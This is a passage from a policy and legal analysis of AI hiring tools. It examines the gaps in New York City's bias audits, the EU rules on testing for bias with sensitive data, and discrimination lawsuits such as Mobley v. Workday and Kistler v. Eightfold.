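British pay gap reporting supports the second explanation. In Britain, whether an employer must report depends on its headcount, a public register shows which employers have reported, and compliance dropped sharply when the regulator suspended enforcement. New York has no such register, whether its law covers an employer depends on facts that only the employer knows, and the department has seldom acted. Under those conditions, few employers would be likely to publish audit results even if disclosure rules generally worked.

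But the British comparison is limited, because a large pay gap mostly threatens a company's reputation, whereas a low impact ratio for a named racial group is closer to legal evidence of discrimination. The law's scope alone does not explain why the clients who paid for audits kept them private, because the law covered their tools. Weak enforcement could explain it, since these clients had little reason to expect a fine.

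Better-designed rules could separate the two explanations. Wright and colleagues would define covered tools by their purpose, so that the law would cover any system that scores or ranks job seekers, however the employer claimed to use it. They would also have employers send audits in a standard format to a common repository. A legislature could go further and require every employer above a certain size to file a yearly statement, even if it uses no tool. Failing to file would then be a violation, and an employer that wanted to hide its tool would have to make a false statement.

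Groves and colleagues recommend considering duties for vendors, and one of their interviewees wanted vendors to publish the audits of every employer that uses their tools. Such a law might suit a state or national government better than a city, because New York City has little power over vendors based elsewhere.

Some employers would lie, so inspectors would also need to visit a random sample of those that claimed to use no tool. Random inspections would be informative even under the present law. If inspectors examined 100 randomly chosen silent employers and found none using a covered tool without an audit, the city could be fairly confident that fewer than about 3% of silent employers were doing so. If they found 40, the city would know that the department had been wrong to see no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

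A government could introduce the new duty for large employers first and compare employers just above the size threshold with those just below it, as researchers did for British pay reporting. If nearly all the larger employers filed accurate statements and published their audits, including the bad ones, the fault would lie mainly with Local Law 144's scope and enforcement. If they still withheld low impact ratios despite regular inspections and substantial fines, that would be much stronger evidence that a disclosure rule cannot get employers to publish figures that others can use against them in court.

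## What a bias audit can and cannot detect

If every employer in New York City that uses a covered tool published its bias audit, applicants could see each group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. But the ratio might look acceptable even when the tool puts one group at a serious disadvantage, because it depends on which applicants the auditor counts, which jobs are combined and which cut-off is assumed.

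### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023, when enforcement began, to early November 2024. In hundreds of hours of searching, they found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports covered 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had audits in the collection, although, according to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software.

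In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. A full audit has 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations of the two), so there are many opportunities for one to be low. Some of the groups are also so small that a few rejections can push their ratio below 0.8 by chance. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone.

A good ratio is harder to interpret. Local Law 144 lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real results for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports did so. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores would average about the same for every group, so such an audit would probably make any tool look fair. In another audit, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

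Three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants, but those people may have applied to other employers. Because employers can share an audit, the retail chain could post one that covers few of its own applicants, or none if it is new to the tool. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. They also found identical results in reports from different companies, which they call "silent duplicates". Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably shared some underlying analysis, so a reader might wrongly count them as four separate pieces of evidence.

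The law also does not say how old the data may be or where it must come from. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) suspect that the applicants in some audits were not from New York, based on the mix of groups. They would require data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city. They work for Eticas, an audit firm that sells software for complying with the law.

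Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One auditor reported whether tools had "passed" various standards, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing. Auditors must report the number of these applicants, but they leave them out of the ratios.

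Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men, 42 of 100 women, and 20 of 40 applicants who did not state their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the 20 unknown applicants who passed might all be men, and the 20 who failed might all be women:

- Men: (50 + 20) / (100 + 20) = 70 / 120 = 58.3%
- Women: 42 / (100 + 20) = 42 / 120 = 35%
- Impact ratio for women: 42 / 70 = 0.60

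If the 20 who passed were women and the 20 who failed were men, women would pass more often and the men's ratio would be 0.81. The published figure of 0.84 is consistent with both cases. Even six applicants of unknown sex, three of whom passed, could bring the women's ratio below 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for the real audits. For each group in turn, they assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to that group. If the tool selected *s* of the group's *a* known applicants, and *x* applicants had missing data, the group's selection rate must lie between these limits:

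- Lowest: *s* / (*a* + *x*), if the tool rejected everyone with missing data
- Highest: (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*), if it selected all of them

They left the other groups' rates unchanged. On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed people with missing data had the same mix of sex and race as everyone else.

Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools discriminate. The first assumption cannot hold for every group, because the same missing applicants cannot all be women and all be men. The second may be too optimistic, since Gerchick and colleagues doubt that people who withhold their details resemble those who give them. Even 28% is a large share of ratios to leave in doubt.

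They recommend that auditors publish such limits, along with the selection rate of the people whose details are missing. That rate would rule out some possibilities in real audits. The example above already uses that rate and is still unsettled, so employers would also need to persuade more applicants to provide their details.

### Pooling results from different jobs

An auditor who combines several jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose one vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs:

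| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Job B | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 270 of 600 (45%) | 0.90 |

The gap in job A is almost four standard deviations, so chance would very rarely produce it. The tool would have had to pass 30 more black applicants for that job to match the pass rate of white applicants. The pooled ratio of 0.90 does not show this gap.

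Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose a tool passes 60% of applicants from each group for one job and 20% for another. If 800 of 1,000 white applicants apply for the first job and 800 of 1,000 black applicants apply for the second, the pooled rates are 52% and 28%, a ratio of 0.54.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* shows how much pooling can hide in practice. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications from the vendor pymetrics, covering 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in the pymetrics database. The models recommended about 58% of applicants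 per position on average, and employers typically rejected the rest.

The vendor tried to remove bias from every model. When its researchers pooled the results, they found no gaps large enough to prompt legal scrutiny, and the independent researchers found much the same. The independent researchers then tested each position separately if at least 30 of its applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

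| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to white rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |

The last column accounts for the number of tests. With hundreds of positions, some would show a significant gap by chance, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. The correction reduced the number of positions showing adverse impact on black applicants from 136 to 82. On average, at most about four of those 82 should be false alarms.

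The 82 positions received 26% of all applications from black applicants. If the models had recommended black applicants for those positions as often as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. Comparing only men and women showed adverse impact on women in under 2% of positions, but 44% of applications from black women went to positions with adverse impact on black women. Local Law 144 requires impact ratios for combinations of race and sex, which is a strength, but pooling data can hide these disparities too.

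These results come from one vendor's games, so they may not hold for software that reads CVs. They also predate enforcement of the New York law. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, and the researchers think they undercounted adverse impact as a result. The researchers could not tell whether the models predicted performance or whether a less discriminatory model was available, so they did not establish that any employer broke the law.

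The researchers recommend measuring adverse impact for each position, as the federal guidelines already do. The city's guidance instead gives an example in which an auditor appears to pool data from several employers. Pooling gives auditors enough data on small groups, and an employer with 20 applicants could not produce a reliable ratio alone. A large employer has less justification for relying on pooled data, and a vendor could publish both the pooled ratio and the number of positions with a significant gap.

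### When the same people fail everywhere

An audit also misses what happens to someone who applies to several employers that use the same vendor. In the pymetrics data, 42 models served more than one company. Few applicants were scored by the same model twice, but those who were got the same score each time. The vendor also reused each person's game results for 330 days, and even different models tended to reject the same people.

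Among people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If the decisions were independent and each position had the average rejection rate of 42%, that share would be about 3%. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* uses a more careful baseline that accounts for each position's rejection rate. For every number of applications, being rejected from all positions was more common than under that baseline. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation.

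The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of repeated rejection in that experiment was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison suggests that sharing a vendor causes the problem, though the experiment covered only entry-level jobs in the United States and the pymetrics data covered many kinds of job worldwide.

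The researchers also simulated how 495 of the models would have assessed 939 of the applicants. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so none was unsuitable for everything. But people usually look for work in a particular place and field. When the simulation allowed for this, an applicant needed to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

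The researchers had no separate measure of ability, so some of these people may have been weaker candidates. Any who were capable suffered a harm that an impact ratio cannot measure, because each tool could pass every racial group at the same rate while all the tools rejected the same individuals. Discrimination law might not help them either, because they might not share a protected characteristic.

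### The median and the real cut-off

For tools that score applicants, the city's audits compare the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This gives the impact ratio an employer would get by passing the top half of applicants. But the chain in the branch-manager example interviews only the top 30 of 500 applicants, or 6%.

The impact ratio changes with the cut-off, as earlier examples showed for groups with different average scores. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, point out that the median measure can miss a disparity even when the averages are equal. In one of their examples, two groups both average 50, but one group's scores vary more. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with standard deviations of 6 and 14. Half of each group scores above 50, so the audit reports a perfect ratio of 1. An employer using a cut-off of 60 would pass 4.8% of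 the first group and 23.8% of the second, a ratio of 0.20.

Filippi and colleagues also examined the scores that ten models trained by a recruitment company gave to 77,460 real candidates. The company used a cut-off of 50 points out of 100. For each model, the researchers compared the median measure with this cut-off, once by sex and once by ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. In four of them, the two methods disagreed about whether a group's ratio was below 0.8, and in three of those the ratio was below 0.8 only at the company's cut-off. For one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the company's cut-off.

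This is modest evidence. One of the three hidden cases was a difference between 0.80 and 0.79, and in the fourth case the median measure flagged a group that the real cut-off did not. However, the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, so the median would probably be a worse guide for an employer that interviews only the top few per cent.

The simplest remedy is to use the employer's actual cut-off. When nobody knows it in advance, Filippi and colleagues suggest averaging the ratio over all possible cut-offs, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. Auditors could give more weight to the cut-offs employers are likely to use. The researchers worked at Holistic AI, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, so they were criticising a measure their own firm had to apply.

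### Age, disability and whether the tool works

Local Law 144 requires no figures on age or disability, and nearly all the published audits covered only the required groups. A tool that rejected nearly everyone over 55 could therefore have perfect ratios for sex and race. Fabris and colleagues cite field experiments that suggest a risk of direct discrimination against older and disabled applicants.

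Age would be fairly easy to add to a bias audit. Disability is harder, because applicants may not want to disclose it and because the category covers people with very different impairments. A video-interview tool might pass wheelchair users at the normal rate and reject everyone with a speech impairment. If wheelchair users were the larger group, the ratio for disabled applicants as a whole could still look acceptable. Auditors would also need to test the tool on particular impairments and check whether applicants can get an alternative to it.

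An audit can also leave out some racial groups, because auditors may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish this exception, since it can exclude Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, among others. The reliability of a ratio depends more on the number of people in the group than on their percentage. A ratio for a handful of people would be of little use, but 2% of a pool of 50,000 applicants is 1,000 people, enough for a reliable comparison.

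The audit also does not test whether a tool identifies people who can do the job. An employer that picked applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1, apart from chance variation, but would learn nothing about their ability. A typing test for a typist's job might have a ratio of 0.7 and still be lawful if the employer could justify it. Judging whether a gap is justified requires both the published ratio and evidence that the tool predicts performance.

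A group ratio is also poor evidence of direct discrimination against an individual. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino recommend counterfactual tests, in which an auditor changes one characteristic in an application and checks whether the score changes. They also warn that an audit of the model cannot measure the effect of later interviews and job offers. Because auditors depend on the data companies give them, the researchers want regulators to retest a small random sample of tools in full.

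### Testing for bias under privacy law

An employer in the EU may face a legal obstacle to testing its tool for ethnic bias, because calculating selection rates by ethnicity requires data on applicants' ethnicity. Unless an exception applies, Article 9 of the GDPR, quoted in a paper by CED (2026), a European dentists' association, prohibits processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs or trade union membership, as well as data on health or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so the retail chain could compare men with women under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but it would need an exception to compare ethnic groups or disabled applicants.

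The AI Act contains an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, which in hiring usually means vendors. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended the exception to employers that use such systems and to providers and users of other AI. The processing must be strictly necessary, and all of these conditions apply:

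- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
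- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

Some of these safeguards make outside checks harder. A New York-style audit depends on an independent auditor, who might count as another party under the ban on sharing. The employer may hold the data on applicants' ethnicity while the vendor holds the model, and the ban could keep them from using the two together. Deleting the data protects applicants' privacy but may destroy figures that a rejected applicant would later need. An organisation could keep the group totals if they no longer identified anyone, but an outsider could not repeat the test from totals alone.

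The exception also permits testing without always requiring it. The amended text expressly imposes no testing duty on employers or on providers of AI that is not high-risk. Vendors of high-risk hiring tools do have a duty to look for bias, but the amendment delayed it until 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act lets them test their tools with ethnicity data but does not require it. Applicants may still decline to state their ethnicity, which would leave European audits with the same missing data as American ones.

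EDRi, Amnesty International and others object in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the exception goes too far and could make the use of sensitive data in AI routine. They argue that pseudonymisation is weak protection because advanced AI tools can work out who the people are. They also see a gap in oversight for systems that are not high-risk, since most of the Act's requirements do not cover such systems. The EU's data-protection authorities were less hostile to the proposal in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, they accepted an extension but recommended a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards.

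Applicants would be giving sensitive details to an organisation that might use them to discriminate. But a tool could still use proxies for those details even if the employer did not collect them. An employer could reduce the risk of misuse by keeping the answers from recruiters and using them only to calculate selection rates.

### Why bans need the same figures

Enforcing a ban on unjustified unequal results requires the same counts of who applied and who passed as a published audit does. General workforce statistics are a poor substitute because they do not count the applicants whom a tool rejected. American employers with at least 100 staff report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC, but the government plans to end that system.

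Missing answers therefore weaken both a ban and a disclosure rule. Pooling and the median measure need not weaken a ban, because a regulator that can demand records could ask for job A's results at the cut-off the employer actually used, whereas a reader of a published audit has to accept the auditor's choices.

Liability may also discourage employers from collecting the data. In the pymetrics study, employers decided whether the vendor could ask applicants for demographic information. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* warns that its own findings may make companies less willing to collect or share such information. It suggests that legislators consider requiring vendors to give independent researchers access, as the EU already requires of very large online platforms.

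## Proving discrimination by a hiring tool in court

A rejected applicant who sues has to prove her case with records that the employer and its vendor hold. A ban on discrimination leads to some disclosure, because courts can order companies to hand over documents. But the applicant must first persuade a judge that her case is plausible, and the leading American lawsuit suggests that court orders may still not cover the most useful records.

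### The steps of proof for one ranking

The retail chain's tool put 20 of 250 men and 10 of 250 women in the top 30 for the branch-manager job. Under Title VII, a woman ranked 210th would have to identify the particular practice that harmed her, here the ranking together with the cut-off at 30. She might not have to say which of the model's inputs caused the gap, because the statute lets the court treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if she shows that nobody can separate its parts for analysis.

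She would also have to prove that the practice caused a disparity. The women's impact ratio is 0.5, but the chain selected so few people that the gap is only about 1.9 standard deviations. Courts commonly look for at least 1.96. If the chain had filled four such jobs with the same results, the gap would be about 3.8 standard deviations. Her case may therefore depend on records of vacancies she never applied for.

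If she gets that far, the chain must prove that the ranking is job related and consistent with business necessity. It might produce a study in which managers with higher scores later ran more profitable branches. She could still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the chain equally well with less effect on women, if the chain refuses to adopt it. For example, if the tool deducts points for career breaks, a version without the deduction might predict profits equally well but put 14 women in the top 30. Her expert could discover this only by rerunning the model on the applicants' data.

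Age and disability claims work differently. In an age case, the employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the claimant cannot win by showing that a better alternative existed. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids unjustified selection criteria that screen out even one individual because of a disability. An applicant with a speech impairment who failed a scored video interview might not need group statistics to prove discrimination.

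The EU's equality directives require less initial proof from the applicant. She must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none.

| What the court must decide | US: Title VII | EU equality directives |
|---|---|---|
| Which practice caused the harm? | Applicant identifies it | Applicant identifies it |
| Does it disadvantage a group? | Applicant proves it, usually with statistics | Applicant establishes facts that support a presumption |
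| Is it justified? | Employer proves business necessity | Employer proves a legitimate aim and appropriate, necessary means |
| Was there a less discriminatory option? | Applicant identifies one that the employer refuses to adopt | Employer deals with it when proving necessity |

American claimants have more to prove, but they have better means of getting evidence if their case survives until discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents from the other. Courts in most of continental Europe allow much less of this.

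### An explicit age limit

These obstacles mattered little in *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, because the software contained an explicit rule. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that in 2020 the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it turned away more than 200 qualified applicants this way. The company rejected one woman who applied with her real date of birth, then offered her an interview when she reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise the same details.

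That was close to a controlled experiment, and it pointed to direct discrimination, which an employer cannot excuse by showing that its software works well. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000 while denying wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the evidence.

The woman ranked 210th would learn very little from the same experiment. If she deleted her career break and applied again, her rank might rise to 45th, but she would still be outside the top 30 and would see only a second rejection.

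iTutorGroup also faced a federal agency with powers to investigate. The EEOC is now less likely to bring cases about unequal results, since a presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give them low priority and the Justice Department's 2026 opinion reads the law narrowly. Private claimants have to bring most of these cases themselves.

### Whether the vendor is liable

The most important private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and a degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He sued Workday, a large vendor of hiring software, in February 2023, alleging that since 2017 he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its software. He applied to one company at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He was also rejected for a job whose requirements, he says,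 matched the work he was already doing for the employer as a contractor.

Mobley sued Workday, the vendor that the employers who rejected him had in common. Suing the employers instead would have meant more than 100 cases, each based on a single rejection. Workday replied that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that it was neither.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case against Workday proceed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Lin held that a company becomes an agent when employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates, whether it uses people or software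 to do this.

Lin contrasted Workday's alleged role with that of a company that makes spreadsheet software. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and drops everyone over 40, the software's maker takes no part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, which goes beyond mechanically applying an employer's criteria.

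Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the knowledge of the employers that use it. The lawyer accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin reasoned that unless agents could be liable, apparently nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

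Judge Lin allowed Mobley's claims about unequal results to proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because a company can know that its tool has unequal effects without intending them. She compared his record of rejections to that of 100 similar, qualified applicants who all fail at one employer. She found that this record, the night-time rejections and the alleged faults in the training data together made bias in the software plausible.

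A plausible allegation does not prove discrimination. Mobley's rejections justify an investigation, but they cannot establish what caused them. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives figures that the plaintiffs attribute to a Workday witness. Employers received more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance independently, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offer. With so many applicants, some would have this result by chance, and it would be more common among people who apply for competitive jobs.

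### Who may join the case

Four other applicants over 40 joined Mobley and described similar experiences. In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward provisionally as a collective action, which people must actively join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". To belong, an applicant must meet three conditions:

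- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- Workday passed the result to the employer or rejected the application automatically.

Workday argued that nobody could belong to the group because the company did not make recommendations. Lin pointed to Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She thought that a "low" score could count as a denied recommendation, and told the parties to work out which scores would count.

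Workday also objected that hundreds of millions of people might be invited to join, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. Applicants did not have to show that they would have been hired, since the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. The standard at this stage was low, and Workday could ask her to reconsider once both sides had exchanged evidence.

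According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination statute protects only existing employees, not applicants, from unintended unequal effects. Two federal appeals courts, the 7th and 11th Circuits, have read the statute that way, but Lin disagreed with them. In July a judge refused to let Workday appeal the point early, as Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). If a higher court sides with Workday, the federal age claim will fail no matter how strong the evidence about the software is.

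California law may offer another route. On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that Workday must face claims under the state's civil rights statute, even from people who lived and applied for jobs outside California. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she allowed these claims because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. She also held that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct under that statute, so the plaintiffs need not first show that any particular employer broke the law. Many hiring-software companies have their headquarters in California, so the ruling could matter for many companies besides Workday.

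The ruling also allowed one plaintiff to pursue a claim that hiring algorithms can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave and screen people out for it. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. Workday called the lawsuit's claims false and said that its technology considers only job qualifications, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

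### The records nobody has to produce

To prove a disparity, the plaintiffs need to know how the software scored people of different races, ages and sexes. They asked for the results of Workday's bias tests and for its customers' applicant data. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on 29 May 2026.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, and the company said the tests were for legal advice, not business purposes. Workday had publicised that it tests for bias, but Beeler held that this did not oblige it to reveal the results.

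The applicant data belongs to the employers, because Workday's standard contract gives each customer "all right, title and interest" in its content (CDF Labor Law, 2026). A party to an American lawsuit has to produce only what it possesses or controls, and Beeler found that Workday did not control this data. The plaintiffs had already demanded the data from employers directly, and some employers told them to ask Workday.

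A year earlier, Lin had been more optimistic about Workday's access to the data. She noted that Workday stored the data, that its contracts let it access the data under a court order, and that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the employer consented. But she was considering how to notify people about the case. Beeler had to apply a stricter test, which was whether Workday had a legal right to demand the data.

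Beeler did order Workday to give the plaintiffs one set of documents, the workforce reports it had prepared for the federal government. Workday uses its own hiring tools, and the reports might show what it knew about disparities among its own staff. They exist only because an old disclosure rule required employers to prepare them, and they now provide evidence for a discrimination claim.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring their other claims as nationwide class actions. Workday opposed that request on 10 November and, in a separate filing the same day, asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that for the overwhelming majority of the collective's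 members, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

Workday also points out that only 112 of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on one of the disputed features, while nearly 500 had not. Applicants reported the same rejections or silence from both groups. This supports Workday's claim that many of the people who joined do not belong in the case. It is weaker evidence that the features have no effect, because most applications to either group fail. Suppose employers without the features made offers to 8% of older applicants and employers with them to 6%. Older applicants would receive a quarter fewer offers from employers with the features, yet nearly all the declarations would still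 report a rejection.

Lin has not ruled on any of this, and a hearing on both filings is scheduled for 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, each person would have to sue alone over a few applications, with the same trouble getting data and far less money to pursue it.

Some of these gaps would not exist if applicants had received better information when they applied. If each employer had told applicants whether an AI feature had scored their applications, it would be clear who belongs in the case. New York City's notice would only partly solve this problem, because applicants learn from it that an employer will use a tool but not which applications the tool assessed. The city's bias audits would not supply the missing age figures either.

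### Suing over undisclosed scores

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, two job applicants sued over secrecy, so they did not need to prove a disparity. They allege that the hiring platform Eightfold gathered personal data about applicants and secretly rated their likelihood of success from 0 to 5, as *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* describes. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the software also labeled applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert" before any person looked at their applications.

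The claim rests mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers reports on people that companies compile for lenders, landlords and employers. An employer that wants such a report must tell the applicant and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must provide a copy, and the applicant can dispute mistakes. If a company wilfully breaks these rules, each person affected can sue for $100 to $1,000 without proving financial loss.

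The plaintiffs suing Eightfold are relying on a disclosure rule that applicants can enforce themselves, a right that Local Law 144 does not clearly give them. They do not need to know anyone else's score, race or age to win. But winning would not establish that the ratings were unfair, and Eightfold could probably keep the same model if it sent notices, collected permissions and handled disputes. The plaintiffs would get copies of their reports, which might help with a later discrimination claim.

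It is uncertain whether the Act applies. Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that Eightfold argued it makes software that employers use internally to analyse what applicants tell them, and is not a reporting agency. That argument would be weaker if Eightfold's scores used data from outside the application. A federal consumer agency advised in 2024 that the Act could cover information that third parties gather for employers, but FindLaw reports that the Trump administration withdrew the advice in May 2025. As of early December 2026, the court appears not to have ruled on Eightfold's motion.

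### Secrecy as evidence in Europe

EU law sometimes lets a claimant use an employer's secrecy against it. The leading case, *Danfoss* (1989), concerned a Danish manufacturer that paid the same basic wage to everyone in a grade and then added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Employees could not tell how the company had calculated their supplements. Their union collected pay data on 157 workers and found that the men earned 6.85% more on average than the women.

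In *Danfoss*, the CJEU held that an employer must prove its pay system does not discriminate if the system totally lacks transparency and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. Otherwise employees could never challenge the system, because they could not identify which criterion caused the gap. The chain's applicants face the same problem with its ranking. If they could show that women fared worse across many vacancies, the reasoning in *Danfoss* would support requiring the chain to explain the model.

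But the workers in *Danfoss* already had the pay figures, and rejected applicants seldom have anything comparable. Galina Meister, a Russian-born systems engineer, applied in 2006 for a software developer job in Germany. The company rejected her without an interview. It soon advertised a similar job and rejected her second application too, giving no reasons either time. Meister suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of whoever got the job.

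The CJEU ruled in *Meister* (2012) that the equality directives gave Meister, a rejected job applicant, no right to know even whether the company had hired anyone. It added that a court could count a refusal to disclose any information among the facts that support a presumption of discrimination. It said the national court should also consider that the company did not dispute Meister's qualifications and had twice declined to interview her. Germany's Federal Labour Court still dismissed her claim in 2013 because it found too little to support the presumption.

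An employer's silence therefore helps a claimant who already has some evidence, though *Meister* does not fix how much she needs. The GDPR's access rights may now help claimants get some of the evidence they lack. If the chain refused to answer an applicant's request, she could cite the refusal in a discrimination case and also complain to a data-protection authority.

Three Italian unions had more success against the delivery company Deliveroo. Riders booked their shifts through an app that opened each Monday at 11 a.m. for those with the best statistics. Everyone else had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m., when the best shifts had often gone. The statistics measured reliability and willingness to work at the busiest times. Riders who failed to turn up, or cancelled less than 24 hours ahead, lowered their reliability statistic.

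On 31 December 2020 a court in Bologna held that Deliveroo's ranking of its riders was indirect discrimination. The ranking treated a rider who missed a shift because of a strike, an illness or a sick child the same as one who simply did not come. The unions' case concerned strikes, and the court treated union activity as a form of personal belief, which Italian equality law protects. Deliveroo already made exceptions for accidents at work and technical failures, so the company could evidently make the software account for some reasons for absence.

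Deliveroo did not explain in court exactly how the algorithm calculated the statistics. The court held this against the company and ordered it to pay the unions €50,000 and publicise the ruling. The unions knew the rule's broad outline and could explain why it would put strikers at a disadvantage, so they did not need the code or figures on how many strikers had lost shifts.

An applicant could use the same method against the chain's ranking if she learned that it deducted points for career breaks. The method would not work against a model that combined hundreds of weak signals, because no single rule would visibly disadvantage anyone. Deliveroo's riders could also learn the system's rules by using it every week, while an applicant who sees one rejection email cannot. Deliveroo had dropped the booking system before the ruling, and the case concerned access to shifts, not hiring.

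EU legislators have since written a stronger version of the *Danfoss* principle into pay law. Under the Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, which member states had to implement by June 2026, an employer that breaks its reporting duties must generally prove that it does not discriminate in pay. A similar rule for hiring tools would give employers a reason to disclose even without the threat of a regulator's fine.

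### State laws that name the tools

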